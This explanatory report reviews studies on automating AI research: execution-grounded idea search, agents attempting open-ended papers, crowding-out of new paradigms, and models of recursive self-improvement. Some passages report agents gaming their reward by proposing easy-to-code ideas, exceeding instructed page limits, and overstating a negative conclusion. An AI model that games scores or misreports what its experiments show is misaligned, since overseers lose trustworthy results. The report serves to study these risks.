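In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns ideas written in plain English into code, runs the code on many chips at once and returns the scores. A language model proposes 50 or 80 ideas at a time. In each later round, it combines the ideas that scored well and proposes new ones that differ from those already tried. They applied the system to teaching a small model to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, and to pretraining a model the size of the smallest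 GPT-2 as quickly as possible.

| Problem | Starting point | Best found by AI | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy after training | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining, time to reach a set loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from students in a Stanford course who were assigned the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat them by removing two safeguards from the standard learning rule and carefully tuning the settings. It found this method early in the search and then stopped improving. Claude Opus 4.5 made pretraining nearly twice as fast, but people competing on a public leaderboard had made it 17 times faster.

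Si and colleagues then tried to train a model to propose better ideas, using each idea's score as the reward. In the mathematics task, the average score rose from 25% to 34%, but the best idea in each round got no better. The model had learned to propose less risky ideas. In the pretraining task, two simple tricks accounted for 51 of its 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 at the end. An idea scored zero if the system failed to turn it into working code, and complicated ideas failed more often, so the training favoured ideas that were easy to program.

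That is a serious drawback in a search for new paradigms, where one excellent idea is worth more than a hundred decent ones. Early RLHF, which needed people, a reward model and a language model to work together, could easily have scored zero.

The ideas were often respectable. Several closely resembled research papers from the previous three months, although the models had no search tool. Si and colleagues did not judge how original the ideas were or test whether the best ones still helped on larger models or other data.

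### Open-ended questions

Researchers looking for a new paradigm have to decide which results would be worth having and what evidence would be convincing, because they don't start with a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work, using the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data.

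For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper, with $3,000 to spend on its own use of the model and separate credits for experiments. Someone who had co-written the original human paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agent's paper on personas got 2 and its paper on tables got 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, most of whom wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and resembled those the original authors had started with.

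The agents went wrong when they first tested those hypotheses. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Because both agents started with their most ambitious idea and rejected ideas quickly, they were left with the dullest ones.

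Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both had plenty of time and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also lost track of their instructions and exceeded the conference's page limit.

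Dropping an idea after one failure would be especially harmful in a search for new paradigms. RLHF and RLVR both had discouraging results on small models, so an agent that worked this way would have dropped both.

### Why two cases prove little

The median answer in the survey of colleagues gave the agents a 30% chance of producing an acceptable paper. If that was right, and the two attempts were independent, both would fail 49% of the time, so the two rejections are not strong evidence that the guess was too high. Even with a true success rate of 75%, both attempts would fail one time in 16.

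The study also has no human comparison. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and a good researcher new to the subject might not have written an acceptable paper in six days either. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this. The team disagreed about whether a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or something else caused the failures.

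To check whether the software around the model was at fault, the team repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own coding tool. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best candidate properly. It found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had mostly done without, but it also made no new contribution. The repeat makes a software fault less likely, but the evidence still covers only two questions.

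Neither question was about a new way to train frontier models, so even two excellent papers would have been only indirect evidence that agents could find a new training paradigm. The failures are also only indirect evidence that they couldn't, because a laboratory would presumably let its researchers step in after 14 hours and tell the agent to return to its first idea.

### Do rising scores change the picture?

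However, agents are quickly getting better at the engineering. PostTrainBench scores rose from 9.9 to 39 in little more than a year. Agents have also improved at speeding up GPT-2 training. In a 2025 test by Zhao and others, cited by Rank and colleagues, the best agents recovered only 46% of the speed-up that people had found, even with hints. Prime Intellect reports that its agents beat the human baseline in a 2026 project listed by Kirgis and colleagues. None of the studies above tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model that OpenAI released with a High rating for improving AI.

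Developers are also starting to train models for this work directly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (November 2026) describes how to generate large numbers of tasks like those in PostTrainBench, so that a model can learn from records of attempts. This training will probably raise scores further. But the tasks come with a goal and a score, and practicing them may not teach a model when to distrust the result of a failed experiment.

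Laboratories could try to score open-ended research by having an AI reviewer grade it, and reliable reviews could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study correctly rejected every final draft. But all the papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Agents may not need to be good at open questions to find new training methods. Researchers already had mathematics problems with known answers and wanted models to solve more of them, so an agent told to raise that score might have arrived at RLVR, given a strong enough model and enough computing power. RLHF is a harder case because much of the research consisted of building a usable score. Similarly, Wen and colleagues expect that in AI safety research, designing good tests will become harder than having ideas and trying them out.

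Continual learning, the most discussed candidate for the next paradigm, may be closer to RLHF in this respect. Before agents could search for a method, someone would have to decide what a model should learn from months of use, what it should forget, and how to measure both in a test short enough to run thousands of times.

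## Could automation delay the next paradigm?

Automation could delay the next paradigm if it made improving current methods so rewarding that laboratories looked less for new ones. Nobody has shown that this is happening. In science as a whole, papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics, and crowded fields are slower to replace their most cited work. These findings may not apply to AI laboratories, which have different incentives from universities. Language models also tend to propose similar ideas, which limits what a laboratory gains from running many of them at once.

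### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert argues that AI will speed up AI research for several years without setting off runaway progress. Runaway progress would require models to keep improving their successors, each improvement to be bigger than the last, and the process to stay efficient as it grew. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects so much friction that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

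Some of the friction arises because agents optimize a single measure, such as the prediction loss in Karpathy's autoresearch. Lambert says the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in training a model well after pretraining lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. PostTrainBench hardly tests this, because agents tune each model for one benchmark. Lambert remembers hype about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the search for network designs and settings, during his PhD. It never changed his job, though he expects language models to achieve more.

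Lambert also doubts that adding more agents will help much. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, let alone 300. Similar models also tend to find the same solutions. Suppose a model can produce 100 different ideas for a problem and each agent picks one at random. Fifty agents will cover about 40 different ideas on average and 500 will cover about 99, so ten times as many agents will test only about 2.5 times as many ideas.

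People also decide who gets computing power. The early improvements by agents use less than $1 million of resources a day, and Lambert thinks laboratories are very unlikely to give agents billions of dollars' worth of computing to develop models from start to finish. He thinks this alone would slow progress only slightly.

He expects agents to automate engineering and then basic research, such as choosing settings and testing network designs. He sees no simple path from that to a discovery like the next paradigm after reasoning models. In Interconnects, he writes that AI will make the industry "supercharged at hill climbing", but he worries that it won't bring the changes needed for continual learning or for world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

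Lambert bases this on his experience and offers few measurements. One reader asked in the comments on Interconnects whether the friction is permanent or temporary. Another pointed out that AI does well where results are easy to check, and asked whether researchers could eventually turn much of their work into such tasks.

Even if Lambert is right, automation would only fail to bring the next paradigm sooner, not delay it. He expects better infrastructure to make experiments faster and larger, which should also help people who test unusual ideas. Automation would cause a delay only if laboratories explored less effectively than they would have without it.

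### How cheap refinements could crowd out new ideas

A laboratory divides its staff and chips between refining the current paradigm and exploring alternatives. If agents make refinement much more productive but barely help with exploration, a laboratory that wants the most progress for its money will move staff and chips into refinement. An untested alternative then loses support even though nobody thinks any less of it.

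A simple model shows when this would lengthen the wait. Suppose a laboratory assigns *x* researchers to refinement and *y* to exploration so as to maximise

*a*√*x* + *b*√*y*

Here *a* and *b* are the productivity of each kind of work, and the square roots mean that each extra person adds less than the one before. The best split is *x*/*y* = (*a*/*b*)². If *a* is twice *b*, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers puts 800 on refinement and 200 on exploration, the same split as in Hyperdimensional's imaginary laboratory. Suppose the average wait for a new paradigm is then 30 months and is inversely proportional to *b*√*y*. The table shows what happens if automation doubles the productivity of refinement.

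| Effect of automation on the productivity of exploration | Researchers exploring | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 200 | 30 months |
| No change | 59 | 55 months |
| 1.25× | 89 | 36 months |
| 1.5× | 123 | 25 months |
| 2× | 200 | 15 months |

Automation delays the next paradigm only if it multiplies the productivity of exploration by less than about 1.4. At 1.5, the next paradigm still arrives sooner because the laboratory's explorers, though far fewer, have better tools. These numbers are invented. A laboratory could also avoid the delay by keeping 200 people on exploration whatever happened elsewhere.

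A new method also has to compete with an old one that keeps improving. Suppose a new method starts out as good as the current one and becomes ten times better in two years. If the current method improves threefold a year, it will be nine times better, and the new one will be slightly ahead. If automation raises that rate to fivefold, the current method will be 25 times better and the new one will look like a failure, unless automation has also sped up work on the new method.

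This problem mainly affects methods that would replace what laboratories already use. A paradigm that added another stage of training, as RLHF and RLVR did, would compete for staff and chips, but it would also benefit from refinements to the earlier stages.

Patching an old paradigm well can make replacing it seem less urgent. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), give the example of epicycles, the small extra circles that astronomers added to keep Earth-centred models of the planets accurate. Better predictions alone would never have led astronomers to put the Sun at the centre. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will likewise help scientists make better predictions from wrong theories, and so keep those theories in use for longer. In AI research, agents that became very good at keeping notes might reduce the demand for continual learning. But a laboratory cares more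 about whether a method works than about whether it explains anything, so it might lose little by keeping a well-patched old paradigm.

### The hardware lottery

An idea's success can also depend on the tools available when someone tries it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the huge numbers of simple multiplications these networks require. Progress came after researchers started using graphics chips made for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

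Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

Once an idea becomes dominant, manufacturers design chips for it, which makes competing ideas more expensive to try. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which were designed to fix weaknesses in the usual image-recognition networks. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips most AI researchers used.

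Coding agents could favour some ideas in a similar way. When Si and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn its own ideas for the mathematics task into code, 84% of them ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 coded the same ideas. A laboratory using GPT-5 could have tested only half as many of these ideas, whatever their merits. In a separate experiment, ideas that a model had reasoned about for longer more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated.

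*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) cites Kuhn's point that the current paradigm shapes the development of new tools. That point applies strongly to agents, because laboratories train them with RLHF and RLVR and then use them to refine those methods.

But favouring ideas that suit the available tools can also speed up progress. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that this concentrates effort on ideas researchers can pursue immediately, though possibly at the expense of others, such as using diffusion to generate text. Hooker questioned in 2020 whether ever larger neural networks were a sustainable path, and much of the progress since has come from larger networks on specialised chips. In hindsight, larger networks look like a good choice, but nobody knows how the alternatives would have done with hardware designed for them.

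### AI use and the range of scientific topics

There is much more data on science as a whole than on AI laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

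To measure the range of topics, the team represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how widely the points were spread in sampled batches of papers. The median spread was 4.63% lower for AI papers than for other papers, and AI papers were less spread out in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call this "collective hill-climbing", like a crowd climbing the same popular mountain by the same route.

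Scientists used AI most in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference. In an AI laboratory, tasks that a program can score may play the same role as plentiful data, which would draw agents towards refining RLVR.

However, a 4.63% difference in range is small next to a threefold difference in output. The study compares batches of papers, so scientists who used AI could still have covered a wider range in total because they wrote so many more papers. AI papers may also lie closer together partly because their abstracts mention the same methods. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Their data come mostly from the decades before language models, and they left out computer science.

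### More papers and less turnover

Automation could also slow the spread of new ideas by flooding a field with papers. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to estimate how fields of different sizes behave.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
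| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share of new papers that rank in the most disruptive 5% overall | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

A correlation of 1 would mean the order of the top 50 stayed the same. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it builds on.

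Chu and Evans think overloaded readers judge new papers by how they relate to famous ones, which discourages authors from writing anything that doesn't fit with them. They also think that when too many new ideas appear at once, none gets enough attention to spread through the field.

Larger fields produce more disruptive papers, even though these make up a smaller percentage of the total. A field with 1,000 papers a year produces about 88 that rank in the most disruptive 5%, while a field with 100,000 produces about 600, only about seven times as many. The extra papers delay the next paradigm only if they stop people from noticing the good ideas.

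Large fields are often old, and an old field may have good reasons to keep citing the same papers. Chu and Evans found that a field's size mattered even after they accounted for the passage of time, but they can't rule out other explanations. Citations are also a crude measure of disruption. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program whose developers won a Nobel Prize, doesn't count as disruptive by a citation-based measure.

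Much of this may not apply to a few rich AI laboratories. Academics need papers and citations for their careers, but these laboratories make money from better models and can test a promising idea before the rest of the field notices it. The first company to find a new paradigm also gains a lead, as OpenAI did with o1, so competing laboratories have a strong reason to keep exploring. But so few laboratories can run the largest experiments that a few managers making the same mistake could hold an idea back everywhere. University researchers can work on an unpopular idea for years, but they usually lack the chips to show that it works at scale.

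Jack Morris predicts that the next paradigm will revive a neglected idea. If he is right, the flood of papers would still matter to laboratories, because it would make that idea harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor say that some AI researchers can already co-author close to 100 papers a year.

### Why automation might help unusual ideas

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) argues that AI may make it easier to search among familiar ideas and harder to reach distant ones, and that theory alone can't determine the net effect on scientific creativity. Automation might still help unusual ideas, for several reasons.

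Cheaper tests could make unusual ideas worth trying. Suppose an ordinary idea has a 10% chance of being worth $1 million, and an unusual one has a one-in-10,000 chance of being worth $500 million. On average, the ordinary idea is worth $100,000 and the unusual one $50,000. If a test costs $80,000, only the ordinary idea is worth testing, but if it costs $40,000, both are.

But if agents suggest more ordinary ideas than the laboratory has chips to test, the unusual one never gets its turn.

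A blog post about Chu and Evans's study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), makes an exception for new tools that individuals or small laboratories can check fairly easily. Its examples are deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR, which both spread quickly. Hooker also wants to make it cheaper and quicker to try new combinations of hardware, software and algorithms. Agents could help by writing efficient code for unfamiliar designs. But they can't change the chips a laboratory already owns, and she puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 to $80 million over two to three years.

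Faster refinement might also bring forward the failures that, according to Kuhn, prompt the search for a replacement. Suppose the current paradigm has four years of worthwhile refinements left and the search for its successor then takes two years. If automation doubles the pace of refinement, the successor arrives after four years instead of six, even if the search is no faster. But automation may also find refinements that people would have missed. If these bring the total to ten years' worth, the successor arrives after seven years instead of six, even with refinement at double speed.

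Failures don't always lead to a new theory immediately either. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how the physicist Hendrik Lorentz defended the ether, the substance thought to carry light. He proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to hide its effects. Einstein's theory did without the ether, but at first the two theories explained the known data about equally well. A program that chose between them by their fit to that data would have had little basis for selecting Einstein's.

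AI researchers have explored new paradigms before the old one failed. Zelikman and colleagues published their early form of RLVR a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, when larger pretrained models were still bringing big gains. So exhausting RLVR sooner may not bring its successor sooner. This history is also evidence against a delay, because researchers kept exploring while refinement was working well.

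### How varied are AI-generated ideas?

Most measurements suggest that language models don't propose a wide variety of ideas. They are trained on text from more fields than any one person could know, so they might make connections that specialists miss, but this would help the search for new paradigms only if their ideas were varied.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The study used cosine similarity, a score that rises towards 1 as two texts become more alike. The models' ideas were more alike than people's in every dataset, by 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). The difference varied widely, from 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. But these are old models, and the tasks included proposing businesses and thinking of new uses for objects, which are very different from AI research.

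Using models from several companies may not solve the problem. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that different models gave similar answers that focused heavily on digital technology. Better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas remained similar to one another.

*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) reports a pilot study that comes closer to AI research. Claude Haiku proposed one future direction for each of 24 researchers in efficient AI, medical AI and video understanding, and it gave similar ideas to different people even in this small group. The paper warns against simply asking for more variety, because a direction also has to suit the researcher. That requirement may matter less for agents, which have no careers or specialisms.

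In the mathematics task, most of the ideas that Si and colleagues collected needed new code: 95% of GPT-5's, 96% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 59% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The rest only changed settings. But every idea was a way to improve the same RLVR run, so even a very varied set would have stayed within the current paradigm.

Si and colleagues also tried to keep the model they trained from settling on its two simple tricks. They penalised ideas for being too similar, but dropped the penalty after seeing no clear gain in the early rounds. Assigning different starting directions worked better for Wen and colleagues. But people chose those directions, and researchers in the same laboratory who read the same papers may also have fairly similar ideas.

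## Would earlier paradigms make AI progress accelerate?

Earlier paradigms would make AI progress faster, but progress would keep accelerating only if each advance helped enough with the next, or if the gaps between paradigms kept shrinking. A rough calculation from September 2026 suggests that the feedback from better AI to AI research is a little over half as strong as it must be for lasting acceleration. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and a new paradigm could strengthen or weaken the feedback.

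### How the feedback works

Cunningham and colleagues model AI progress as a loop. Better algorithms let a laboratory train a more capable model with the same computing power, and that model then helps researchers find further improvements faster.

Diminishing returns work against acceleration, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, cites an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

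To see which effect is larger, suppose a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency is 100 and rises by 50 a year, which is 50% growth. Once efficiency reaches 200, it has to rise by 100 a year to keep growing at 50%. So the yearly gain has to double whenever efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate constant. If the gain more than doubles, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues express this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Progress accelerates by itself if

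*d* + *c* × *h* > 1

Here *d* is the direct elasticity, which measures how the yearly gain responds to efficiency when capability stays the same. Diminishing returns lower it, and economists put it well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. The other two elasticities describe the feedback loop through AI, where *c* measures how much capability rises with efficiency and *h* measures how much the yearly gain rises with capability.

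The condition assumes a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power, which is why Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration. Progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips, but that acceleration then depends on the company continuing to buy them. Feedback too weak to pass the threshold still makes progress faster than it would be without feedback.

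### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

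The 15% comes from two estimates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of effort has come with a doubling of efficiency. Across past models, doubling the training compute has added about 4.5 points to the index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency adds as much. For progress to keep up its pace without outside help, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point.

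The actual figure is based on a survey in which Anthropic's research staff reported producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Spreading this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8 gives about 9% per point, so each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5 times. Reaching the threshold would have taken almost a twelvefold gain in productivity over the same 16 points.

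The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it measures what staff produce, while research also needs computing power. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, the 9% falls to about 3%. The survey and the index scores refer to different models, since staff were asked about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are counted up to Opus 4.8.

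Other weaknesses suggest that the 9% may be too low. It is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return to each point is rising. In the later staff polls, which METR distrusted, the reported gain doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newest internal model. If that were accurate and research output also doubled, the newer model would pass the threshold as long as it scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5.

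The threshold also depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The table below shows the threshold for other published growth rates, assuming research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5× | 18% |
| 3× (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 3.5× | 13% |
| 10× (Anson Ho's best guess) | 7% |

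If Ho is right, 9% per point would already be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster, since laboratories now use much more computing power for coding agents. With efficiency growing tenfold a year, 9% would no longer be enough if effort grew more than about 3.7-fold.

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who also co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They say they are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

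One direct test suggests that AI agents soon stop finding large improvements. METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found the first improvements cheaply but gained little more after a few thousand dollars per run. People's returns to further spending fell much more slowly, and each 1% of extra speed cost them roughly $2,500. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they may not apply to research in general.

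The calculation also leaves out the extra revenue that a better model earns, which the company can spend on chips and data for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues show that this revenue loop can produce acceleration even where the research loop is too weak to do so alone. They expect it to work more slowly than the research loop, and investors still fund much of the laboratories' spending.

### What a new paradigm would change

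Cunningham and colleagues don't include training paradigms in their model. The extension below is this report's own, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose *d* is 0.5, *c* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.5. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, so progress slows unless something from outside keeps it going. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate falls by about 7%.

Suppose a new paradigm doubles capability once and changes nothing else. With *h* at 0.5, efficiency then grows 41% faster. But the total is still 0.9, so growth slows as before. By the time efficiency has risen 32-fold, it is growing no faster than it was just before the paradigm arrived.

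A different paradigm might add nothing to capability at first but make further gains more useful for research. If it raised *h* from 0.5 to 0.7, the total would be 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.06. Growth would then speed up by about 4% with each doubling of efficiency.

| Yearly growth in efficiency at the time | At the start | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new paradigm (total 0.9) | 3× | 2.5× | 2× | 1.7× |
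| Capability doubles once (total 0.9) | 4.7× | 3.3× | 2.4× | 1.8× |
| Capability becomes more useful for research (total 1.06) | 3× | 3.5× | 5.1× | 25× |

After two years, the two paradigms look almost the same, so someone who saw progress speed up after a new paradigm couldn't tell from the pace alone whether the speed-up would last.

Repeated one-off gains can keep progress fast without making it accelerate. In this example, a paradigm that doubles capability supports a 32-fold rise in efficiency before growth falls back to its old rate. If such a paradigm arrived every five years, efficiency would grow by an average of 2× a year. If one arrived every two and a half years, it would grow by 4× a year. Automation that halved the gaps once would therefore move the field to a faster but steady pace. Progress would keep accelerating only if the gaps kept shrinking, say from five years to four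 and then to three.

The gaps between paradigms would keep shrinking only if faster progress made each new paradigm arrive sooner. That is plausible for paradigms that need better models first, as RLHF and RLVR did. But those better models came partly from larger training runs, which better algorithms alone can't supply.

It is hard to say whether any past paradigm raised *h*. Cunningham and colleagues think that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. RLVR arrived between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it may have made capability more useful for research. But GPT-1 and GPT-2 were too weak to help with research at all, so any method that improved the models would probably have produced some of the difference.

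A new paradigm could also weaken the feedback loop between better AI and faster research. If it needed much larger experiments, a laboratory short of chips would benefit less from a more capable AI assistant.

Genewein and colleagues treat paradigm shifts and AI self-improvement as separate routes to more powerful AI, each of which could boost the other. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture, and count continual learning as an evolution of current methods. They think these shifts are nearly impossible to predict. Much like Kuhn, they expect them most likely to come once current methods stop improving.

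### Gains that help AI research but little else

Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while AI's usefulness for other work grows slowly. The feedback loop needs models that are good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, as distinct from broad capability across the rest of the economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because algorithms are easy to test and computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

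Suppose efficiency doubles once a year and each doubling makes models 20% better at a wide range of jobs. If efficiency later doubles twice a year but each doubling adds only 5%, models get better at those jobs by about 10% a year instead of 20%. Most people would see progress slow down even though efficiency was growing faster.

If the next paradigm resembled RLVR, which helps most where a program can check the answer, models would get better at speeding up training code and tuning settings. But they might get no better at judging which unfamiliar idea deserves a year of work. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that agents will make steady algorithmic progress and still be poor at finding major breakthroughs. Faster refinement would then end once the worthwhile refinements ran out.

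Genewein and colleagues give another reason why the loop might stall. AI that improves itself needs feedback on whether it is improving, and nobody knows how to provide reliable feedback on general ability fast enough, especially once systems surpass people.

However, the distinction between narrow and broad may not be clear-cut. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system optimizing for a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates its weights while in use. That would be a form of continual learning, so a narrow system would have found a new paradigm with broad effects. For this to happen, the benchmark would have to reward such learning.

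### Would full automation be enough?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the best-known case that automating AI research could make AI progress accelerate, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider a scenario in which AI can do every task in AI research and the amount of hardware is fixed. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, and these would improve the software further.

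They illustrate this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many of them, but each doubling also takes more papers than the last. Progress slows down if the number of papers needed triples each time, and accelerates if it rises by only half.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed, if tripling | Months taken | Papers needed, if rising by half | Months taken |
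|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In theory, efficiency in the accelerating case becomes infinite after eight months. Physical limits would stop its growth before then, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to think those limits lie just above human ability.

To find out which case is more realistic, they ask how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If the answer is above 1, progress accelerates. They draw on Epoch AI's estimates: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Even for image recognition, which they consider the most relevant, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4.

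Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures miss. Better prompting and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, and new abilities count for more than efficiency alone. These adjustments bring their best guess to between 1 and 4. But past gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and researchers may have found easy improvements each time a new scale became affordable. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. They conclude that accelerating progress is at least fairly likely, but nobody can be confident either way.

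In Eth and Davidson's scenario, doubling the software doubles the research effort, so a return of exactly 1 would keep progress at a constant pace. The estimated range has 1 near its middle, so it can't settle whether progress would accelerate, and each adjustment is a judgement that could shift the answer. Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1. The historical figures also include gains from new methods that people invented along the way, so returns might be lower if automated researchers could only refine one paradigm.

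Even with a return below 1, progress could be fast for a while. If the return were 0.7 and the first doubling of software took a month, each further doubling would take 35% longer than the one before. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

Eth and Davidson also suggest that a shortage of hardware might lead to a new paradigm. With plenty of AI researchers and too few chips, the field might turn to methods that need fewer experiments, or even design AI systems directly without training them. They give no example of such a method competing with today's models.

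Forecasters were more doubtful. In an August 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (training compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8%.

### Delays from retraining and adoption

A better algorithm can't help with research until a laboratory has trained a model with it, which takes about three months for a leading model. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, Tom Davidson concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not prevent it.

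Laboratories can use more efficient training to finish sooner rather than to make the model more capable. Davidson estimates that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, it would have to double six times, because the laboratory would use one doubling to halve the training time. Acceleration would therefore take about 20% longer.

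His spreadsheet model gives a much longer delay. One version starts with a 100-day training run at a time when software is already improving ten times as fast as today. Software then takes five months to reach the model's end point without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first run lasts 30 days instead, the end point comes after about ten months. The 20% figure is based on the assumption that laboratories will have gradually shortened their training runs as research sped up, so retraining would slow progress more if full automation came suddenly.

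New paradigms take longer than new versions of a model to improve the assistants that researchers use. RLVR took two and a half years to get from publication to a leading model, about ten times as long as a three-month training run.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates how strong the feedback is from how long it takes. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case, and in his model AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement leads to more than one improvement of the same size. The number is

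*R* = *χa* / *σ*

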